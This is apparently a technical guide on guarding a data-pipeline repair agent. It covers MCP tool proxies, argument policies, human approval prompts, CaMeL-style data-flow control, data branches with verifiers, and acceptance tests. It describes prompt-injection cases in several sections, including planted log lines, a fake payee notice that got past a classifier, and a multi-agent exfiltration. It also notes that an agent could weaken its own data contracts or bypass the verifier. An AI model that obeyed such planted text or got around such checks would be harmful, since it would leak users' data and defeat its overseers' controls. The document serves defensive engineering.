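All three models are small, and the test did not let them refuse, which probably raised the rates. Uppala also tested a separate set of 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy, this time letting the models answer without calling a tool. With only the prompt rule, Haiku made no call in 99% of them, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. A prompt rule may therefore work well with a good model that is free to refuse, but a team cannot assume this of its own model without testing it.

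The 0% in the last column follows from the proxy's design, so it would hold for any model and any wording. The proxy sits between the agent and the MCP servers and never shows the model a forbidden tool. It checks the agent's role again at each call, because a model can guess a hidden tool's name or read it in a planted log line.

The guarantee covers only which tools the agent can call through the proxy. An agent that is allowed to use `run_query` can still query the drivers' bank details. The proxy also does not help if someone assigns a tool to the wrong category, an attacker poisons a permitted tool's description, or the agent delegates to a second agent with broader permissions. An agent with command-line access may be able to bypass the proxy altogether.

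Removing tools did not consistently help with legitimate requests either. Compared with the prompt rule, it raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, although the proxy blocked no legitimate call.

### From the tool list to the arguments

For the repair agent, a team can arrange the checks in this order:

| Check | Where it runs | What it could stop |
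|---|---|---|
| May this role see the tool? | Server or proxy, when listing tools | An analyst's agent learning of `merge_branch` |
| May this role call it? | Gateway and server, at each call | A planted log line that names a hidden tool |
| Do the arguments fit the policy? | Gateway, server and database | A query on the table of bank details |
| May the data go to this destination? | Gateway or host | Passengers' trips sent to an outside address |
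| Does a person agree? | Host | A merge that nobody expected |

The first two checks need only the caller's role and the tool's name. The later ones require more information about the task, so they are harder to get right.

A server can base its tool list on the caller's token, but the Model Context Protocol forbids the list from changing as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. The lakehouse therefore cannot hide `merge_branch` until the agent has run the pipeline successfully. It has to list the tool from the start and reject any merge requested before the pipeline has succeeded.

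Checking arguments requires a policy for each tool. If the team records which jobs and branches belong to the current repair, part of the policy could be:

```python
def allowed(tool, args, repair):
    if tool == "get_job_logs":
        return args["job_id"] in repair.failed_jobs
    if tool == "run_pipeline":
        return (args["pipeline"] == "taxi"
                and args["branch"] in repair.branches)
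    if tool == "merge_branch":
        return args["branch_id"] in repair.tested_branches
    return False
```

The last line rejects any tool without a rule, so a tool that the server adds later stays blocked until someone writes a rule for it. A rule for `run_query` would have to interpret SQL, which is easy to get wrong, so the database role should control which tables the agent can read.

Some defences have a language model write the policy from the user's request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these, Progent, on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which simulates tasks such as banking and booking travel, Progent lowered task success by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points, depending on the model. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, success fell from 46.7% to 6.7% with one model and from 36.7% to 1.7% with another. A request like "Fix last night's run" is also open-ended,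 because the right action depends on what the log contains. For pipeline repair, a policy the platform team writes in advance is probably safer than one a model derives from such a request.

A gateway can also use a classifier, a model that judges whether a call looks dangerous. The gateway in *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) checks the schema, the agent's trust level, its rate of calls and known attack patterns, then runs a classifier and finally applies a list of policies. Son tested it on 101 prompts using the F1 score, which is 1 if a system catches every dangerous call and raises no false alarms. The full gateway scored 0.789, which still leaves many errors. Without the classifier, the score fell to 0.357, so the handwritten rules did poorly alone.

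Attackers can also reword their text until a classifier accepts it. Ma, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite attacks over six rounds, telling it only how often each version succeeded. PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious text from tool results, had stopped all the original attacks on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. One of these was an ordinary-looking bill with a notice that the payee's account had changed. No sentence in it read as a command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker. A log line that names a malicious package as the fix for an error could work the same way.

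### Limiting where data can go

If the repair agent only needs to report to one internal channel, the wrapper for the messaging tool can fix the recipient, just as the `merge_branch` wrapper fixes its target. The passenger's comment could still affect what the agent writes, but not who receives it.

An agent that has to write to different people needs a check on each message. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, propose a design that also keeps most private data from the model. In their example, an agent sends an invoice to an approver:

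1. A gateway stores the invoice and gives the model a reference to it with a short summary.
2. The model proposes sending that reference to the approver's address.
3. The gateway assembles the complete request, including the recipient, the channel and the version of the invoice, and a policy engine approves exactly that request.
4. A separate program, the only one that can send email, checks that the approval matches the request, is recent and has not been used before. It then inserts the real invoice and sends it.

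If the agent changes the recipient after step 3, the approval no longer matches and the email does not go out.

In tests with GPT-4o mini, an unprotected agent leaked private data in 93.95% of 496 cases, while SecureClaw leaked it in 3.23%. With SecureClaw, success on ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. The design would be harder to use for diagnosing faults because its summaries keep at most eight items from any list and cut text fields at 512 characters. A summary of a 200-line log could easily omit the line that names NumPy.

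### Asking a person

A policy can check that a branch passed its tests, but it may not account for the finance team closing its books and wanting no changes today. The server can therefore prompt the engineer to confirm a merge.

The server asks by returning an `input_required` result, as described earlier. For `merge_branch`, that result might look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
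  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_merge": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Merge 'numpy-fix' into main? This replaces table B. Row count: 41,200 before, 41,188 after.",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "confirm": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
          },
          "required": ["confirm"]
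        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "signed-state-from-server"
}
```

The client shows the engineer this question. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires it to make clear which server is asking and to let the user decline or cancel. If the engineer agrees, the client repeats the original call with the server's `requestState` and this addition:

```json
"inputResponses": {
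  "confirm_merge": {
    "action": "accept",
    "content": { "confirm": true }
  }
}
```

The other possible actions are `decline`, for an explicit refusal, and `cancel`, for example when the engineer closes the window. The server should merge only if the action is `accept` and `confirm` is true.

A signature on `requestState` prevents the client from changing it but not from sending it twice. If each approval may count only once, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* makes the server responsible for recording which approvals it has used. The same document says the client gets the answer from the user "or other sources", so a host can be programmed to accept everything, and the server cannot tell whether a person answered. Confirmation therefore protects against a misled model only if the host passes the question to a person.

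Supabase's current server has a tool called `confirm_cost`, which Supabase describes as confirming that the user understands the cost of a new project or branch. But the model calls this tool, so it could confirm the cost without asking the user, unless the host requires approval. In the July Model Context Protocol announcement, Supabase said that the new flow would let its tools prompt the user directly about such costs and about deletions.

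Not every client can show these questions. django-stateless-mcp (2026) reports that, as of 10 August, Cursor and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code could show them, Gemini CLI returned an error, and ChatGPT's web version had no documented support. Clients declare their support with each request, and a server must not send a question to a client that has not declared it. The lakehouse should refuse the merge if the client has not declared support or if the agent is running unattended.

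There is little direct evidence on how carefully people read approval prompts. Supabase expects users to tire of approving calls, and Invariant Labs suspected that many choose "always allow". An investigation can take a dozen or more calls, most of them harmless reads. An engineer who has to approve each one will probably pay less attention by the time the merge comes up for approval.

It is therefore better to ask the engineer only about calls where a mistake would be serious. The question should contain facts the engineer can check, such as the row counts above. The server should compute these facts itself, because an explanation written by the model may repeat what an attacker planted in the log.

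### Separating the plan from the data

The checks described so far don't consider where a call's arguments came from, so they treat an email address that the engineer typed the same as one that a passenger planted in a log. Data-flow control distinguishes the two by tracking the source of each value.

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A privileged model reads only the user's request and other trusted text, and writes a plan as a short Python program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their labels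 and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose an engineer asks the repair agent to email the rows that broke the taxi pipeline to the table's owner, whose address is in the log. The privileged model might write:

```python
log = get_job_logs(job_id="taxi-run-2")
owner = quarantined_model("Find the table owner's address", log)
rows = run_query("SELECT * FROM trips WHERE fare IS NULL", branch="main")
send_email(to=owner, body=rows)
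```

A passenger's comment in the log tells the agent to look up the bank details, and also gives the passenger's own address as the table owner's. The first instruction has no effect, because the privileged model never reads the log and the plan contains no such query. The second works on the quarantined model, which returns the passenger's address. When the plan reaches `send_email`, the values have these labels:

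| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `owner` (the passenger's address) | Job log, through the quarantined model | Data team |
| `rows` | Trips table | Data team |

The policy for `send_email` requires the recipient to be someone who may read the body:

```python
def check_send_email(to, body):
    if to.value in body.readers:
        return "allow"
    return "deny: recipient may not read this data"
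```

The passenger is not on the data team, so the interpreter blocks the call and no email leaves the company. The check works even if nobody recognises the comment as an attack.

But if the comment had named the wrong member of the data team, the email would have gone through. A stricter policy that required the address to come from the engineer would prevent this mistake, but it would also block the email when the log contains the owner's real address. Blocking legitimate calls like this one is a major drawback of data-flow control.

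### The cost in task success

Ma, Li and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off on AgentDojo, using their rewritten attacks:

| Model | Task success, no defence | Task success, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
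| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences tested, but it also reduced task success the most for four of the five models. Its value depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4o mini, it stopped attacks that otherwise succeeded more than half the time. With Haiku, it reduced attack success by 1.3 percentage points and task success by 29.8 points.

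AgentDyn reports that no model completed any of the benchmark's tasks with CaMeL. Ma, Li and colleagues did not repeat that test, because CaMeL needs many policies written for each set of tasks. A company would also have to write such policies for its own tools.

*SPA* (2026), a later design that also plans before it acts, shows how much blocked calls can reduce task success. With planning but no flow control, it completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks, and four attacks succeeded. With flow control, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but task success fell to 29.0%. The flow-control checks stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input.

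CaMeL lowers task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on 112 professional tasks in which one agent directs four specialists. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These figures include the loss from separating the plan from the data, but not the further loss from policies on where data can go, because the tests used none. The researchers also had to add descriptions of what each tool returns, which matter for CaMeL as they do for code execution.

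Several newer designs try to reduce the cost:

- ROPE checks the origin of only the sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient. On AgentDojo, it lowered task success from 66.7% to 59.6% with GPT-4o mini and from 77.2% to 66.7% with GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-4o mini, 4.4% of rewritten attacks still succeeded. ROPE and the AutoDojo study share a lead author, so an independent test would be useful.
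- *APPA* (2026) helps the agent find another way to finish after a blocked call. None of 720 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 64% to 77% of tasks. Comparison versions left open to attack completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded.
- CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before running any of it. A team could require that every path to `merge_branch` first passes through `run_pipeline` and an approval. If some path does not, the checker returns that path and the privileged model revises the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it can also reject safe plans.

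Pipeline repair is difficult for all designs that set the plan in advance. A CaMeL plan can include branches, such as one step for a missing table and another for a library error, and the log can determine which one runs. But the log can't add a step that the privileged model didn't foresee, and an unfamiliar fault may need one. So it may be better to let an ordinary agent investigate, with read-only tools and no way to send data out, and use a fixed plan with labelled data only for reporting what it found.

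### When one agent instructs another

Dividing work between agents creates a new weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had the quarantined model summarize it, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

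The coordinator's privileged model never saw the planted text, but its plan inserted the summary into the message to the notification agent, which treated that message as its user's request. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the planted instruction as trusted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the label marking the text as untrusted was lost when the coordinator passed the summary to the notification agent.

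Multi-CaMeL splits every message between agents into two parts. One contains instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if any of it depends on a tool's output. The other contains data, which the receiving agent's plan can use but its privileged model cannot read. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so this benchmark cannot measure how much a defence would help such a model. On the professional tasks, the stricter messages lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

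## Keeping writes reversible until they are verified

A permitted call can still write incorrect data to a table. If the repair agent misreads a log, or follows a planted suggestion that its role permits, checking the call's arguments may not reveal the error. The platform can keep the agent's writes out of production until a program or a person has examined the resulting tables.

### How a data branch works

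Bauplan stores its tables in Apache Iceberg, an open format that creates a new snapshot of a table each time it changes and keeps the old ones. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the platform builds branches from these snapshots. At each change, the platform's catalogue records a commit, which lists the current snapshot of every table and points to the previous commit. A branch is a name for the latest commit in a chain of commits, and production reads the branch called `main`.

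Suppose `main` lists snapshot A1 of table A and snapshot B1 of table B. A successful repair changes the lists as follows:

| Step | `main` | `repair` |
|---|---|---|
| Create `repair` from `main` | A1, B1 | A1, B1 |
| The pipeline writes table A | A1, B1 | A2, B1 |
| The pipeline writes table B | A1, B1 | A2, B2 |
| Merge `repair` into `main` | A2, B2 | A2, B2 |

Creating the branch copies no data, because the branch and `main` start at the same commit. When the agent writes, the platform stores new files for the new data and shares everything else, a technique called copy-on-write. The merge is atomic, so readers of `main` see either both new tables or neither. It only updates the catalogue, so it takes little work even for large tables.

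In Python, the sequence looks like this:

```python
before = client.get_commits(ref="main", limit=1)[0]
repair = client.create_branch("repair", from_ref="main")
run = client.run("taxi_pipeline/", ref=repair)

if run.success() and verify(repair):
    client.merge(repair, into="main")
```

The variable `before` holds the commit to return to if somebody later finds a mistake. The platform's `revert_table` method restores one table at a time, so an engineer who restores only B leaves the old B beside the new A. Restoring both tables on a fresh branch and then merging that branch is safer.

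### A run that succeeds and a run that fails halfway

Iceberg makes each change to a single table atomic, but a pipeline writes several tables. If the taxi pipeline writes directly to `main` and crashes after its first step, `main` lists A2 and B1. Both are valid snapshots, so the storage layer reports no error, but B1 came from the old version of A. A report that joins the two tables would mix old and new data.

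Bauplan's `run` command opens a temporary branch even when the user runs a pipeline on `main`. According to *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the platform writes all the tables to that branch, runs any tests there, and merges and deletes the branch only if nothing failed. After a failure, it leaves the branch open so that an engineer or agent can inspect the partial results.

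| | Run succeeds | Run crashes after writing A |
|---|---|---|
| Direct writes to `main` | A2, B2 | A2, B1 |
| Temporary branch | A2, B2 | A1, B1 |

*Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026), a companion paper on concurrency, compares this with multi-version concurrency control, which databases such as Postgres use to serve many users at once. Each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began, and publishes all its changes or none. A database can guarantee this because one program controls both storage and computation. A lakehouse separates them, and one pipeline may combine SQL with several versions of Python.

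Their example uses Airflow, a common pipeline scheduler. A step's own code writes a file to cloud storage and then returns. If the step crashes after writing the file but before returning, Airflow records a failure even though the data has changed. Bauplan's functions only receive and return tables. The platform does the writing, so it can tie every write to a branch.

Bauplan's researchers found a gap in this protection when they described commits, branches and runs in Alloy, a language whose software searches small cases for violations of a rule. In one case, a failed run leaves a branch with A2 and B1. A second agent creates its own branch from that one, does other work and merges into `main`, which then contains the mismatched pair. Hiding failed branches would prevent this, but it would also stop an agent from fixing the second step and reusing A2. The *GitLake* paper leaves the problem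 to future work. Until then, a team could have its merging program reject any branch that descends from a failed run.

Creating a branch is fast enough that every attempt can have its own. In Bauplan's production records, 95% of branch creations take about 80 milliseconds or less, with hundreds of thousands of new branches a week. About ten in 100,000 merge attempts run into a conflict. These are the vendor's own figures, and they describe large pipeline jobs. The temporary branch adds overhead that would matter more in a system with many tiny updates.

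### The pipeline-repair experiment

Tagliabue and Greco tested these ideas in October 2025 on the broken taxi pipeline. Their script first launched the faulty pipeline, so the agent always had a failed job to find. In their simplified listing, one line declares the software for the pipeline's first step:

```python
@bauplan.python("3.10", pip={"pandas": "2.0"})
```

The line pins the version of pandas but not of NumPy, so an installer may choose NumPy 2.0, which makes pandas 2.0 crash. Specifying an older NumPy version on the same line could fix this. The second step has its own environment, with different versions of Python and pandas, so changing the first step's environment does not affect it.

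The researchers could switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the hosting company Together AI by changing one setting. The two models they name are Claude Sonnet 4.5, used in the sample run described earlier, and GPT-5-mini, their example of a model that failed.

Success rates, token use and the number of tool calls varied greatly between models, but the paper gives no figures. It also does not list the verifier's checks. Its main observation is that the lakehouse showed "no disruption or unsafe behavior" even when a model failed to repair the pipeline.

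The design makes that outcome likely, since an unsuccessful repair never reaches `main`. The paper does not report two harder tests, one with a repair that appears to work but produces wrong data and one with an agent that follows an attacker's text. Tagliabue and Greco call their prototype a feasibility demonstration, not a full benchmark. The vendor ran it on its own platform and chose the fault. Newer models would probably repair the pipeline more often, but the design kept failed repairs out of production regardless of the model's ability.

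### What a verifier can establish

The verifier in the experiment is a function that takes a branch and returns true or false. It runs outside the agent's loop, and the branch can be merged only if it returns true. Bauplan's *Overview* calls this sequence Write-Audit-Publish.

Tagliabue and Greco borrow the idea from proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee proposed in the 1990s for running programs from untrusted sources. The computer's owner states safety conditions in advance, and the program's author supplies a formal proof that the program meets them. The owner doesn't need to trust the author because the owner's machine checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

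In pipeline repair, the data engineer has the role of the owner and the agent has the role of the author, but the agent supplies tables instead of a proof. A verifier examines one set of tables for the properties the engineer thought to check, whereas a formal proof covers everything the program could do. Tagliabue and Greco acknowledge that such verifiers concern the business meaning of the data more than formal properties.

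A verifier for the taxi pipeline could use the same methods as the agent:

```python
def count(where, branch):
    sql = f"SELECT count(*) AS n FROM B WHERE {where}"
    return run_query(sql, branch)[0]["n"]

def verify(branch):
    # 1. B has the same columns and types as in production.
    same_columns = (get_table_schema("B", branch)
                    == get_table_schema("B", "main"))

    # 2. Every trip has a zone and a fare of at least zero.
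    bad_rows = count("zone IS NULL OR fare IS NULL OR fare < 0", branch)

    # 3. The number of trips is within 5% of the last good run.
    old, new = count("true", "main"), count("true", branch)
    similar_size = abs(new - old) <= 0.05 * old

    return same_columns and bad_rows == 0 and similar_size
```

These checks would catch an empty table, a missing column or a join that duplicates every trip. Now suppose the agent rewrites the join to avoid the pandas function that crashed, and matches each trip to the zone where it ended, not the zone where it began:

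| Trip | Fare | Zone in the correct table | Zone in the wrong table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70.00 | JFK Airport | Midtown |
| 2 | $12.50 | Midtown | Harlem |
| 3 | $55.00 | Harlem | JFK Airport |

The wrong table has the right columns, no missing values and the right number of rows, so `verify` returns true. A check on total fares would also pass, because the total is $137.50 either way. But the revenue for pick-ups in Midtown is $70.00 instead of $12.50, and anyone who uses table B to decide where to send taxis will get the wrong answer.

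A stronger check is possible for this fault. Bauplan records the starting commit and code of every run, so the verifier could run the repaired pipeline on the inputs of the last successful night and compare the result with that night's table B. A change of library version should leave the values the same, apart from small rounding differences, so the comparison would expose the wrong zones immediately. It would not work for a repair that is supposed to change values, such as removing duplicate trips, unless the engineer can say in advance which rows should differ.

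The agent must also be unable to change or avoid the verifier. If it has permission to merge into `main`, it can skip the check, so a separate program should hold that permission. That program should record the branch's latest commit before verifying and refuse to merge if the branch has changed since, because the agent could otherwise write to the branch after the check passes. If the same agent writes the verifier, the verifier may repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

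In the companion paper, an engineer confirms the merge after the verifier has passed. The engineer could catch the wrong zones by looking at revenue by zone, but would probably approve them if shown only row counts.

### Moving checks into the pipeline's types

Some checks do not need a separate verifier. Montana, Marc and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Usual Type(s)*, describe a new version of Bauplan's development kit, still in beta when they wrote, in which a pipeline declares a data contract for each table. A contract for table B might be:

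```python
class CleanTrips(TableSchema):
    trip_id: Annotated[Int64, Required]
    zone:    Annotated[String, Required, PickupZones["zone"]]
    fare:    Annotated[Float64, Required]
```

`Required` forbids missing values, and a contract can also restrict a column to a fixed list of values. `PickupZones["zone"]` states which table the column comes from. Software enforces the contracts at three points, and the aim is to fail as early as possible:

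| When | Example of an error it catches |
|---|---|
| While someone writes the code | Calling a method that tables do not have |
| Before the run starts | The second step needs a column that the first no longer declares |
| Before the platform stores a result | A trip without a fare |

The earliest check works only for Python, because the type checker on the developer's machine does not read the SQL steps. With contracts in place, the example verifier would no longer need to check columns or search for missing values.

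Montana and colleagues also discuss errors they call "shifting semantics", in which similarly named columns mean different things and the result of combining them looks correct. The wrong taxi zones are an error of this kind. Declaring a column's origin helps a reviewer by making the intended meaning explicit. But a Python step can contain any code, so the platform probably cannot confirm from the finished table that the values came from the declared source.

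Contracts are stored alongside the pipeline code that the repair agent edits, so an agent that cannot produce a fare for every trip could delete `Required` from the contract. The team should keep the contract for a production table where the agent cannot change it, or have the verifier compare the contract with the approved one. The paper gives examples of errors that contracts catch but does not measure how many real failures they prevent.

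### Testing the four answers of "no"

Tagliabue and Greco raise four objections to letting agents work on production data, and answer "no" to each:

| Can an agent ... | Their reason for answering no |
|---|---|
| reach data it should not? | The platform does all reading and writing, and checks the role behind each API key |
| run untrusted packages or reach malicious websites? | Functions run in isolation without internet access, and the owner can restrict packages to a list |
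| damage production data? | Partial runs stay on a branch, a person can control merges, and past commits remain |
| push silent bugs to production? | The verifier has to accept the branch |

The answer about forbidden data holds if "should not" means "has no permission to". The agent never receives credentials for the underlying storage, so it cannot get around the platform's access rules. But those rules are only as narrow as the role someone wrote, and a branch does not narrow them.

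*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Columbia University, distinguishes the safety of a system's state from the safety of its data. Branches protect the state, but they don't control what an agent learns or where it sends that information. In one example, an agent is allowed to read only totals from a table of expenses. It asks for a department's total travel costs, then for the same total without one employee. Both queries follow the rule, but subtracting the second total from the first reveals that employee's travel expenses.

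In many set-ups, even an ordinary read discloses data to another company. Snowflake warns customers that tool results leave its platform for the MCP client and, through it, the client's model provider. Discarding the branch afterwards does not retrieve those results, or any data that an attacker obtains by prompt injection. Tagliabue and colleagues argue in the companion paper that governance follows once a lakehouse handles concurrent work correctly, which is convincing for writes but not for reads.

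**Untrusted code.** The lakehouse runs agent-written code that nobody has reviewed. Running it in isolation, without internet access, is good evidence for the claim that it can do little harm. The owner has to set up the package list, and the guarantee covers only functions that run inside the lakehouse. A smolagents agent also writes its actions in Python, which runs wherever the team runs the agent, so that code needs its own sandbox.

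The answer on damage to production is the best supported of the four, provided the agent cannot merge on its own. The mismatched tables in the Alloy model show that it does not always hold. Reverting also takes time, and readers may use a bad table before anybody notices it. If other jobs have since added good rows to the table, restoring the old snapshot removes those as well.

**Silent bugs.** Tagliabue and Greco qualify this answer with "no more than humans can", but they offer no comparison with human error rates. The wrong taxi zones pass a reasonable verifier, so the answer depends on how good the checks are. Agents can also produce changes much faster than people can review them, so Sheng and colleagues expect verification to become the next bottleneck.

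Rules inside the database could catch some errors that a general verifier misses. Ang and colleagues give the example of a tax agent that must not deduct more than half the cost of a meal. Their system adds this rule to each query that writes to the expenses table, so the database enforces it whatever the agent intended. Across five database engines, enforcing rules this way added almost no time to a standard set of analytical queries. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an F1 score of only 0.4 when asked to judge whether queries broke a simple rule. The database rules do not yet apply to data once it leaves the database for a Python script, a prompt or another tool.

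### What other platforms offer

Few platforms combine isolated branches, merging and a way back. Most offer one or two of them:

| Mechanism | Example | Can the agent test a fix safely? | How a fix reaches production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Snowflake, Google Cloud SQL | No | Someone else makes the change |
| Clone | Snowflake, Databricks | Yes | Someone repeats the change in production |
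| Branch without merge | Neon | Yes | Someone repeats the change in production |
| Branch with merge | Bauplan, Dolt | Yes | The merge publishes it |
| Time travel | Snowflake | No | The agent writes directly, and someone can restore old data |

A read-only mode suits an agent that only diagnoses faults. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* recommends Cloud SQL's read-only mode for sessions that use MCP tools and describes it as more robust than the standard Postgres options. The mode is off by default.

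Snowflake and Databricks can create clones that share data with the original, much as a branch does. In Bauplan's benchmark, these clones took about 100 times as long to create as Bauplan's own branches. For repairs, it matters more that neither company had a ready-made way to publish all of a pipeline's tables together, according to Sheng and colleagues. The team would have to write that step itself and handle a crash partway through.

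Time travel lets a user query or restore a table as it was at an earlier time. Snowflake's *Parameters* gives a default retention period of one day, which customers on the Enterprise edition can extend to 90. With the default, an engineer who discovers on Monday that an agent made a bad write on Friday night can no longer use time travel to undo it. Setting the period to zero turns time travel off, and users with sufficient rights can change the period for a single table, so the agent's role should not include that right.

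Neon and Dolt are transactional databases, not lakehouses. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested them alongside other branching systems on five kinds of agent work. No system completed all five within two hours. Neon read and wrote data quickly but took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch. Dolt created branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

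The heaviest tests created 1,000 branches or more, but a pipeline repair needs only a few, so these results matter less for repairs. Neon, Dolt and several simpler systems completed a lighter test that resembles a repair, in which an agent finds which of 1,000 transactions caused an error. The agent replays the first 500 on a branch, checks for the error, and keeps halving the range, which takes about ten branches.

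### What no rollback can undo

A data branch covers only the platform's tables, but Databricks offers agents tools for Gmail, Slack and Microsoft 365 alongside its SQL tool. If the repair agent emails the finance team that last night's revenue was $2 million and the verifier then rejects the branch, the email stays in their inboxes. Ang and colleagues mention official tax filings as another example, since a filing has legal effect once the authority receives it.

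Queries also cost money, even if nobody keeps the results. By default, Snowflake completes in-progress queries when a session loses its connection, and it lets a single query run for up to two days. An agent that starts a huge query by mistake and then crashes could leave the company paying for it. A short time limit and a spending cap have to be in place before the repair starts.

A database branch doesn't capture changes on the agent's own machine, such as edited files and installed packages, but other software can. Columbia University's *Inside the Research Shaping Agentic Data Environments* describes two open-source tools, StateFork and Waypoint, that let an agent save and restore its whole computing environment. Restoring only the database or only the environment can cause errors. For example, a Python program may still hold information about the columns of a table that no longer exists.

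The practical remedy for messages, payments and filings is to delay them. The repair agent can write its email to a table on the branch, and a separate program can send it after the merge. If the verifier rejects the branch, the email disappears with it. Delaying doesn't work when the agent needs an answer to continue, such as when it has to ask a table's owner what a column means. That message has to go out during the repair, so the team should limit who can receive it and what it can contain.

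## Testing and monitoring the deployment

Before the repair agent works on production data, the team has to test whether the limits it configured hold. Some of those limits, such as the server's permission checks and the verifier, are fixed code that normally gives the same result for the same input, so testers need many different cases but seldom have to repeat one. The agent's behaviour varies between runs, so testers have to repeat each case and judge the results statistically.

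### Acceptance tests

The tests should run on a copy of the platform with invented data but the same model, tools, roles and software versions as in production.

| Test | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | The agent completes a share that the team fixed in advance |
| Forbidden calls | The server refuses every call, and nothing changes |
| Instructions planted in returned data | No private data leaves, and no unapproved change reaches production |
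| Another user's handle | The server refuses it and reveals nothing about the branch |
| Bad branches | The merging program rejects every one |

To test ordinary tasks, the team can replay past failures whose correct repair it knows, including some where the agent should stop and ask. Without this test, an agent that refused everything would look safe. A program should compare the resulting tables with the correct ones instead of trusting the agent's final message. A small sample leaves the success rate uncertain. If the agent repairs 34 of 40 pipelines, the measured rate is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 93%.

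Testers should send forbidden calls straight to the server, without a model. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a lesson from PortSwigger, which makes the testing program Burp Suite, explains that an MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client, so hiding a tool from some users doesn't stop them from calling it. Testing only through an agent can also miss flaws. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often sanitized malicious arguments, for example by escaping quotation marks, before sending them to a vulnerable server.

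A test of the lakehouse's refusals could look like this:

```python
forbidden = [
    ("merge_branch", {"branch_id": untested_branch}),
    ("run_query", {"sql": "DELETE FROM trips", "branch": "main"}),
    ("run_query", {"sql": "SELECT * FROM bank_details", "branch": "main"}),
    ("delete_table", {"table": "B"}),    # not in the agent's tool list
]

before = snapshot("main")
for tool, args in forbidden:
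    assert refused(send(tool, args, token=agent_token))
assert snapshot("main") == before
```

The last line catches a server that returns an error after making the change. The same calls should also fail with no token, an expired token and a token for a different server. PortSwigger lists authentication that "fails open" as a common flaw, meaning the server lets requests through when its check does not work. The client needs a test too. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to stop if an authorization server's metadata does not declare support for PKCE, so testers can set up a server that omits the declaration and check that the client stops.

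To test whether the agent follows planted instructions, testers should put them in every field an outsider could influence, including log lines, table values, column names, error messages and job names. A fake row of bank details with a unique number makes leaks easy to detect. Testers should record whether the agent attempted the harmful call as well as whether it succeeded, because if the database blocked an attempt, it was the only barrier left. They should also plant some instructions late in long sessions. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) notes that defences that inspect one turn at a time can miss a server that is harmless at first and becomes malicious later.

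To test handles, one user creates a branch and a second user, using their own token, tries to merge it. Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* describes a related test for servers that still use sessions, in which the tester repeats a valid request with the session identifier but without the access token. If the server answers normally, anyone who learns the identifier can act as the session's user.

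The bad branches should include an empty table, duplicated trips, the table with the wrong taxi zones, and a branch that somebody changed after the verifier accepted it. The wrong zones are the most useful case because the example verifier accepts them.

### What a clean test result shows

If the agent ignores the planted instructions in all 300 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n*.

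| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

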